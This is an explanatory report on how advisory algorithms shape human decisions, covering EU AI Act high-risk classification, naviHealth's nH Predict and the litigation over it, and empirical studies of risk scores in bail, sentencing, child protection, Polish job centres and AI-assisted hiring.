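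The draft also covers providers who split one system into several. A vendor might sell separate modules that extract facts from CVs, compare them with the job description and sort the results, and claim that each performs a narrow task. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that authorities would assess these modules as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, expressly to prevent circumvention. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that providers may still separate components that are genuinely separable. A translation tool that a company also uses for its contracts and website would probably qualify.

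### Self-assessment and the new dates

As in Colorado and California, the company first decides for itself whether the rules cover its product. But a provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. A regulator could use the database to find every hiring product whose maker claims an exemption. A Colorado firm that decides its scores have no material influence may keep no record of how it reached that view.

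The record is less informative about how people use the product. The provider writes the assessment before the first sale and may not know how each customer will use the tool, which can be preparatory where recruiters open every CV but decisive where they read only the summaries. National authorities can re-examine a system that they suspect is high-risk, and the Act provides for fines if the provider misclassified it in order to circumvent the requirements. Because that wording makes motive relevant, a provider whose assessment was honest but optimistic may face only an order to comply.

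None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus has delayed it. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed abolishing the database entry for exempt systems, but Secure Privacy, writing in July, still lists the entry as an obligation that comes with the exemption.

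The guidelines have also been late. The Commission had to publish them by 2 February 2026 and took comments on the draft until 23 June, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The draft is dated 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. Until the Commission adopts one, a provider can plan around the narrow reading of the four conditions but can't treat it as settled. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

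Article 22 may change too. The Commission's omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would amend the GDPR (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. A bank that could have employed loan officers might then lawfully let software refuse loans, as long as applicants could still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The proposal kept the words "based solely on automated processing", so it would leave open how heavily a lender may rely on a third party's score before that score counts as the decision.

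## nH Predict: a health insurer's prediction described as a guide

Austria's employment service monitored how often counsellors changed a computed result, so that it could step in if some never did. Former employees of naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers, say their supervisors tracked a similar figure to discourage departures from a computer's prediction of how long patients would stay. They say managers questioned staff whose patients stayed longer than predicted, and that staff who kept missing the prediction risked their jobs.

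nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth says the program is a guide and that only doctors decide to stop paying for someone's care. No court has ruled on whether that is true. Even if it is, the prediction may have determined when coverage ended for many patients, because of how the company managed the people who used it.

### What the program predicts

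Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. About half the people eligible for Medicare are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. These insurers must apply Medicare's criteria, but they can review a stay in progress and stop paying once they conclude the patient no longer needs daily skilled care.

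*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of the pair's four investigations for the health news site STAT, describes how the program works. A naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, including how much trouble they have eating with a spoon. The program finds similar patients in a database of six million and produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay, such as 16.6 days, and a target discharge date.

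How long similar patients stayed can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The program would then count their early departures as normal recoveries. NaviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the predictions' accuracy.

NaviHealth began managing nursing-home stays for UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. NaviHealth also worked for Humana and many regional insurers. Their plans and UnitedHealthcare's together covered more than 15 million people.

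Insurers had reason to shorten some stays, because for decades some nursing homes had kept patients longer than necessary and billed Medicare for it. Most patients would also rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. So shorter stays don't by themselves show that naviHealth wrongly refused care. Several former employees told STAT that the program helped them understand what a patient was likely to need.

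### Who decides, according to the company

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from managers, describes the review process. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, review patients already in nursing homes. A coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. If the coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who decide using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*).

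The company's lawyers concede in the filing that the program had some role in reviews. It helps coordinators choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule. Until May 2023, staff also ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director. The lawyers write that directors "have never relied on" the program to refuse such requests. But the sworn statement they cite says only, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use the program to deny care. It does not cover what directors did with the reports they used to receive.

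In at least one case, a medical director did cite the prediction. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a Medicare Advantage plan from Security Health Plan, another naviHealth client. The program predicted a stay of 16.6 days. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She could not dress herself or walk without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the director might have refused her without the prediction, but it suggests that the prediction can play a part in refusals.

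### The 1 per cent target

Internal documents obtained by STAT are the strongest evidence of how naviHealth managed its staff. In 2022 the company set coordinators a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. For 2023 it lowered this to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to the total across patients, so if the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101 days between them.

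Former coordinators told STAT that they could be disciplined for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth said it was "false" that it gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. NaviHealth said the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient.

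The target's effect depends on whether it applied to the company or to each coordinator. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but actual stays vary around a typical prediction of 17 days with a standard deviation of eight days. Across 100,000 patients, these differences would cancel out, and the company would meet the target without putting pressure on anyone. A coordinator with 27 patients would miss it about 46 per cent of the time by chance alone, and even one with 300 patients would miss it about 36 per cent of the time. A target applied to individuals would therefore penalise many coordinators just for having patients who recovered slowly.

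The documents suggest that naviHealth did track individuals. The 1 per cent figure appears in one coordinator's performance goals for 2023, and a presentation to staff compared coordinators' results with it month by month. But the change from 3 to 1 per cent may exaggerate how much stricter the target became. The 2023 goals counted patients who left early, for example to return to hospital, and those short stays offset long ones. The 2022 goals did not mention patients who left early.

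### From a prediction to a refusal

Suppose the program predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days of care, and her coordinator thinks she will need 24. The coordinator does not have to follow the prediction.

The prediction affects what people expect and when the coordinator reviews the case. According to a training document, coordinators were to discuss the predicted date with the patient and the nursing home on the first visit, so that a later refusal would not surprise anyone. Former employees say naviHealth told them to time reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. If that date is day 17, the coordinator considers then whether the patient should leave. If the review took place on day 24, nobody would question the week in between.

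The coordinator can then approve another week or refer the case to a medical director. With 27 patients predicted to stay 17 days each, the 1 per cent allowance comes to about four and a half days for the whole group. Seven more days for this woman would exceed it unless other patients go home early. Approving them also means more work for the coordinator. Supervisors asked coordinators to explain extensions, and managers raised the possibility of retraining those who requested them repeatedly. Referring the case gives the supervisor less to ask about. One coordinator with 27 patients, or 40 in a busy week, told STAT that it was impossible to process every case properly.

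The medical director has full authority to keep paying, but relies on a file that the coordinator put together. In 2021, employees complained that one director kept overruling their recommendations to continue care, in some cases for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains directors to read the whole file.

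If the director refuses, the letter cites Medicare's criteria and a doctor takes responsibility. The woman can appeal, but appeals also counted against staff. Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Another coordinator said she was told to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that naviHealth could start another review. The company said there can be good reasons for repeated refusals, such as when installing a wheelchair ramp had delayed a discharge.

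Inspecting the program would reveal only an estimate of 17 days. The estimate would be the same if naviHealth had no target and gave coordinators half as many patients, but far fewer stays might then end on day 17. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), an article in Colorado Lawyer by the personal injury lawyer Rick Wagner, explains how workload and performance measures can make an advisory tool decisive without any written policy. In its hypothetical example, an insurer delays or denies the claims that a tool flags unless an employee documents why the tool should be ignored. Disagreeing with the tool therefore takes extra work that a busy employee doesn't have time to do.

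Insurers used an earlier program, Colossus, in much the same way. From the late 1990s it recommended settlements for injury claims, and insurers called it advisory. Colorado Lawyer reports that litigation and regulators' investigations showed it often put heavy pressure on adjusters' offers.

### What the reversals and denial rates show

The patients who sued over nH Predict say it has a 90 per cent error rate, and news reports have often repeated the figure. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases it on the share of refusals that insurers or judges reversed on appeal. The patients make this claim "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but the source they cite covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

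Reversals on appeal would be a poor measure of the program's errors even if the figure were right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and a reversal shows that the insurer made a bad decision, which may not have come from a bad prediction. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives figures for all kinds of advance approval in Medicare Advantage. In 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, so reviewers found about a tenth of all refusals to be wrong. Patients did not appeal the other 88 per cent, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10 per cent to almost all of them.

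The rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate is better evidence that something changed. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed by the patients' lawyers, quotes the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) as finding that the company refused 8.7 per cent of claims for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. UnitedHealth Group replied that the Senate investigation also covered other tools, including one for authorising care automatically.

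Rules unrelated to any prediction may also have contributed to the rise in the denial rate. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth barred front-line staff from approving nursing care for certain groups, including most permanent nursing-home residents. Those requests had to go to a medical director, and employees said that directors usually refused them. NaviHealth disputed this and said complex cases needed a doctor. It dropped the restrictions in November 2023. The rise in the denial rate fits the claim that naviHealth's management led to more refusals, but it does not show how many were due to nH Predict.

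### Where the lawsuit stands

The case, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Potter writes that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare promises in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the patients can argue that it broke this promise. UnitedHealth says the only issue is whether it used nH Predict in place of doctors. If the court agrees, the company might win by proving that a medical director made every refusal. The patients argue that the predictions were recommendations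 in name only, because staff could not depart from them.

In early 2026 the two sides disputed which documents the company had to hand over. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators never refuse care. But coordinators can approve care, and one who stops approving extra days sends more patients to someone who can refuse them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators from November 2017 onwards. The company must also produce documents on the program's goals and on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but it does not have to disclose the source code or data. If the pressure came from targets and workloads, the personnel documents will be more useful to the patients than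 the code would have been.

The order does not decide whether naviHealth used the program to make coverage decisions. In August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against paying damages based on insurance premiums, according to *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

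### Cigna's bulk denials

The allegations against another insurer, Cigna, are simpler. Patients are suing over a claims-review system called PxDx, and Potter reports that, according to their complaint, it let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the figure is right, the doctors had formal authority over every claim but no time to use it, like the housing clerk who confirms forty refusals without opening the files. Measuring the time spent on each case would reveal this kind of review. It would reveal less at naviHealth, where a coordinator might spend an hour with a patient, conclude that she needs another week, and still not approve it.

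### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Some laws try to prevent automated refusals by specifying who may refuse care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician to decide that care is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also bars insurers' software from relying only on data about groups of patients, or from replacing clinicians' decision-making.

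Federal rules for Medicare Advantage are similar. Since January 2024, insurers have had to base these decisions on the individual's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

If the allegations against Cigna are true, PxDx would break a rule of this kind, because nobody can consider a patient's history in a second. These rules are much harder to apply to NaviHealth's process. A medical director who reads the file and applies Medicare's criteria has done what these laws require, even if the file arrived on day 17 because of the prediction and the coordinator had given up arguing for more time. The ban on ending care because of a prediction "alone" does little here, since a refusal letter can always cite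 another reason. The California law's ban on supplanting clinicians is more promising, because coordinators are clinicians too. But a regulator would need to see the targets to enforce it, and the law probably doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal Medicare law overrides state law so broadly.

The SCHUFA judgment's reasoning would fit this mechanism better because it depends on how strongly a prediction determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the refusal. The Senate report similarly called for regulations to restrict the influence of predictive technology on human decisions, according to AJMC's *Insurers’ AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*.

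A rule could also address the pressure directly by forbidding insurers to judge staff on how closely their decisions match a prediction. Colorado's draft rules offer a small protection of this kind by discouraging insurers from having subordinates review their superiors' decisions. Insurers would object that they need to spot coordinators who approve weeks of unnecessary care. They could have a second clinician who hasn't seen the prediction check a sample of each coordinator's files against Medicare's criteria. This would cost more than comparing decisions with predictions, but a coordinator whose patients were sicker than average could pass the check.

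## Bail, sentencing and child welfare: what officials did with advisory scores

Finding out how many of naviHealth's refusals were due to nH Predict would require a comparison with similar patients whose reviewers did not see a prediction. Researchers have made such comparisons in courts and child protection offices, where officials saw a score or recommendation in only some cases and were free to ignore it.

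The tools are simple by the standards of 2026, and most add up points for facts such as earlier convictions. The cases date from 2000 to 2022. The studies show how officials respond to a number, a class or a recommendation, but they provide less evidence about software that writes persuasive reasons for its advice, which might sway people more.

### Recommendation against score: bail in Kentucky

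After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. In spring 2011 the employee could also tell the judge the defendant's risk class. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for factors such as missed court dates and pending cases. Up to 5 points meant "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 or more "high", and judges heard the class but not the points.

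On 8 June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, a lenient decision by the standards of the time. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk class, based on about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

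Once judges received the recommendation, the share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly changed. A judge who had heard "moderate" already knew everything the recommendation conveyed, so its information alone does not explain the increase.

Defendants with 13 and 14 points allow a closer comparison because their records are nearly the same. After the law, those with 13 points, just below the line, were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of that gap arose because they were labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and part because defendants with 14 points more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points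 attributable to the recommendation.

Some judges may have started using the risk class only when the law made it compulsory, because the employee did not have to mention it before then. Albright estimates how common this was by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the class in about 80 per cent of cases. Correcting for the other 20 per cent puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of defendants with a risk score of 14 got lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions near that score by 30 to 40 per cent.

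Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. The judge could hear at once that they were low-risk, so the recommendation added no new information. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

A company that replaces the word "reject" with a risk class therefore probably reduces its tool's influence, but the class can also affect decisions. Before June 2011, Kentucky's tool gave a risk class but no recommendation, and defendants just inside the low-risk class were an estimated 7.9 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just outside it. That difference is at least as large as the recommendation's effect at the other line, although the estimate comes from less than three months of data. Removing the recommendation but keeping the class would probably have left much of the tool's influence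 in place.

Removing a recommendation also leaves judges to decide how strict to be, a choice the recommendation would have made in advance. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency for 90 per cent of defendants, when judges had been granting it to only 32 per cent. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 points, but the same scores could have supported a cutoff of 4, which would have matched what judges were already doing.

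Several features of Kentucky limit how far the result applies elsewhere. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may defer to a statute more than a recruiter would to a vendor. Judges who rejected it had to give a reason, so the estimate includes the effect of that small burden. Adding a recommendation may also have a different effect from removing one, because people may keep following a rule they have learned. Albright cites a study by David Hausman in which release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so that study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

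### Virginia: different sentences, same total

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who would normally have been locked up. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment. Judges followed this recommendation in 44 per cent of cases, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019).

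That figure is an agreement rate, so it doesn't show what the recommendation changed. To measure that effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly got it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

The total number of people locked up did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares offenders eligible for scoring with others, before and after the change, in about 64,600 cases. Eligible offenders' chance of incarceration rose by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Judges probably also responded when the box was empty, sending fewer low scorers to jail but more of everyone else. Some sentences therefore became harsher, even though the tool could recommend only leniency.

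Judges' discretion also reduced the tool's effect on young people. Because young people reoffend more often, being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier periods in custody. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four.

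These overrides were not random, but they meant that the policy achieved little of what its designers wanted. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The tool also predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance. In a pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the first had the higher score about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

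The estimates at the cut-off apply only to people with scores near it. Prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve, so some of the discretion was theirs. About 30 per cent of apparently eligible cases had no recorded score, partly because court staff skipped the form when the two sides had already agreed on a sentence.

### Dane County: a small average effect

At a defendant's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides between release on a signature and cash bail. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, randomly gave the judge or withheld the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score that came with a recommendation. The judge was free to ignore it.

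The preliminary results showed only a small overall effect on the judge's decisions. The assessment appeared to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it classed as risky. Opposite shifts partly cancel out in an average, so the tool may have influenced more cases than the overall figure suggests.

The judge also had reason to depart from the advice. The researchers calculated that the judge's decisions were better than the recommendations unless one considers a new offence or a missed court date much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

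The trial's main weakness is that it evaluated only one judge, as *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out. A judge who sees the score in some cases can learn from it and apply that knowledge to cases without it, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show that the measured effect depends on how researchers divide the cases among judges. It also depends on how accurate the tool is, since judges are likely to respond less to a tool that is often wrong.

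*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from documents, without a hearing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who received the PSA in one trial followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, which is again only an agreement rate.

### Child protection: scores that staff questioned

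According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year to its child maltreatment hotlines and cannot investigate them all. A model estimates how likely an investigation is to end with the child placed outside the home. Hotline staff see the score and decide whether to send an investigator.

Some of the risk scores shown to child welfare staff were wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used these errors to test whether staff could tell. Staff were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so they were not simply obeying the number. They used their experience and outside information to send investigators to some low-scoring families, according to the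 study's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

The study also found that staff behaved differently once they had the tool, so they were not ignoring it. Their lower rate of following wrong scores is good evidence that they did not obey the tool automatically, but wrong scores may still have determined the outcome in some cases.

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based mainly on the family's history with the agency. The tool made no recommendation, and nobody had to look at the score. According to meeting notes, teams consulted it in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

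The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of families with or without the tool, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Someone who compared scores with decisions would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

But children whose scores were available to the team later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, while the estimate for a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment just meets it. When teams had the scores, investigators also found injuries more often among the children they visited, which suggests that teams were choosing different families to investigate.

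Grimon and Mills think the score changed what teams paid attention to. Because it summarized the family's past, workers could spend less effort looking that up and more on whether the new report described a change. The meeting notes fit this explanation, because teams with the score more often mentioned custody, siblings and whether a problem was new. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The trial cannot rule out that any number would have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

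Colorado's proposed presumption depends on whether decisions match the output, so it could often fail to cover a similar effect in hiring. The 2026 Act's wording about altering "how" someone makes a decision fits what happened in these meetings much better. But a law that covers such effects also covers some that help the people concerned.

### Poland: a category that clerks could hardly change

Polish officials had much less discretion. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2020) describes a computer program that job centres there used from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers, and the program assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of support the person could receive, such as training or an apprenticeship.

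Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. In many cases the profile blocked people from getting specific kinds of help, and the rules made a profile difficult to change. A low override rate under such rules would be poor evidence that clerks agreed with the program, because a clerk who disagreed might have had no practical way to override it.

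Clerks may have had more influence over the answers. One question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work, with 22 fixed replies. A clerk who thought someone needed training could perhaps have chosen the reply most likely to produce a suitable profile, and the records would show no override. This could happen wherever staff enter the data themselves. Stevenson and Doleac looked for it in Virginia, where probation officers and prosecutors filled in the forms, and found no sign that these officials had moved scores across the cut-off.

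*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the published law mentioned the three profiles and the different support available to each, but did not explain how the program assigned people to them. The job-seekers Niklas describes did not know how the profiling worked.

### Who gets the blame

The officials in these studies were nearly all free to disagree, but the consequences of disagreeing differed.

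| Setting | What officials saw | What they had to do to depart from it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | Class and recommendation | Say a few words to a court employee | 30–40% more lenient decisions near the line |
| Virginia, sentencing | Recommendation, with the score on a later page | Nothing | 6-point difference in incarceration at the cut-off; no change in the total |
| Dane County, bail | Score and recommendation | Nothing; the judge could ignore it | Small average effect |
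| Allegheny, child protection | Score | Get a supervisor's approval in some cases | Staff followed wrong scores less often |
| Colorado county, child protection | Score from 1 to 20 | Nothing | Same number of investigations, fewer injury admissions |
| Poland, job centres | Profile | Get past rules that made changes difficult | The profile determined the help available |

Albright's explanation for Kentucky is that a recommendation to release gives judges some protection from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have been harmless. Judges who worry about their reputation therefore have a reason to be too strict. When the recommendation is to release, a judge who follows it can point to the legislature if something goes wrong.

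Judges in Virginia gave Stevenson and Doleac a similar account. The state had a separate tool for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. After courts adopted it, sentences for people convicted of rape fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some protection against public anger over lighter sentences.

Fear of blame can also make judges follow harsh advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before their re-election votes, judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges and the tool were the same throughout, so the tool's accuracy cannot explain the change.

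None of this proves that blame was the cause in Kentucky. McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) develops a more general theory in which a recommendation changes people's preferences as well as their beliefs. On that view, a person may dislike going against advice even if nobody will find out. Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy.

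If staff follow a score because they fear blame, a company that wants them to judge independently may achieve little by training them to think critically, as long as their manager questions them only when they depart from the score. Former NaviHealth coordinators described such a workplace.

### Reasons, time and other information

Requiring officials to justify departures from a tool's advice probably increases the tool's influence. Virginia's judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and about 80 per cent of sentences complied. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, judges followed it only 44 per cent of the time. They did not have to explain a refusal, because the usual sentence still counted as compliant. The comparison is imperfect because the guidelines offered a range of sentences and reflected past practice more closely. But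 Stevenson and Doleac also conclude that tools like Virginia's are unlikely to bring about reform without a meaningful penalty for ignoring them.

Having to justify an override does not always deter officials. Allegheny's staff overrode scores they had reason to doubt even when a supervisor had to agree. The requirement probably matters most when officials have only a weak reason to disagree, such as a vague impression from a short call.

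Officials with little time have fewer chances to find a strong reason. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) reports that pretrial hearings last two to five minutes. Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because judges in both Kentucky and Dane County decided quickly, but the measured effects differed.

In the Colorado county, a team member read the latest report aloud before anyone looked at the score, which did not take that report into account. The county also trained workers with examples in which the score was a bad guide. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, yet state law required an investigation. A child with a long history would score high even if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect. Workers therefore knew what kind of mistake to expect and had the information to correct it.

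A hiring manager who reads the same CV that the software scored has no such advantage. A company could copy the Colorado design by withholding some information, such as the interview, from the software. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving a tool less data can improve decisions when a person has the final say, although their trial did not compare versions of the tool.

Extra information does not guarantee good judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A few judges did better, and *Man and machine* reports evidence that such judges may be better at picking out what matters from the extra information. A high override rate shows that officials feel able to disagree with the algorithm, but the people they judge may be no better off.

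### Between rubber-stamping and free choice

Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendation more often than they followed it, yet it still appears to have influenced them substantially. After the law changed, they granted the recommended lenient bail to about 46 per cent of the defendants it covered, and about 15 of those 46 percentage points appeared only after the change.

Companies often defend a tool by pointing out that staff also consider other information. Albright recalls that when researchers found racial bias in a health-care algorithm, its developer replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements". Kentucky judges also had information besides the recommendation, including the alleged offence and the defendant's record.

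A Kentucky bail judge would probably pass California's test for human involvement if it applied to courts, yet the recommendation still changed many decisions. But businesses can also cite evidence that people who see an output don't always adopt it, since Virginia's judges refused most of the recommendations they received and Allegheny's staff recognised some bad scores.

The same tool can also have different effects in neighbouring offices. A brief by Stevenson and Doleac for the American Constitution Society (2018) describes "tremendous variation across judges" in Kentucky and Virginia in how closely they followed the advice. In Virginia as a whole, the tool had no clear effect on racial disparities in sentencing, but the disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. A vendor's study showing that its score had little influence at one company is therefore weak evidence about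 its influence at another, where managers may have less time or more to fear from a mistake.

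## Hiring recommendations and AI summaries: what experiments show

The judges and social workers in those studies decided real cases, so researchers could not deliberately give them bad advice, as they can in laboratory experiments on hiring. In the largest such experiment on racial bias, from the University of Washington and Indiana University, people who chose job applicants without AI showed no significant racial preference. People who saw biased recommendations mostly adopted the bias (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*).

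### Screening with biased recommendations

The researchers recruited 528 participants online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three applicants for interview. Two of the qualified applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked that person. In the remaining scenarios, participants had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the experiment measured which group got two places.

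Participants first chose without advice. They then completed three more scenarios with simulated AI recommendations, one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased, in random order. The severely biased tool recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank the résumés and used the rate at which the models favoured White applicants, or reversed it. The table covers the 1,526 scenarios that remained after exclusions, some due to an error in the recommendations.

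| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Well-paid jobs: people did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Low-paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
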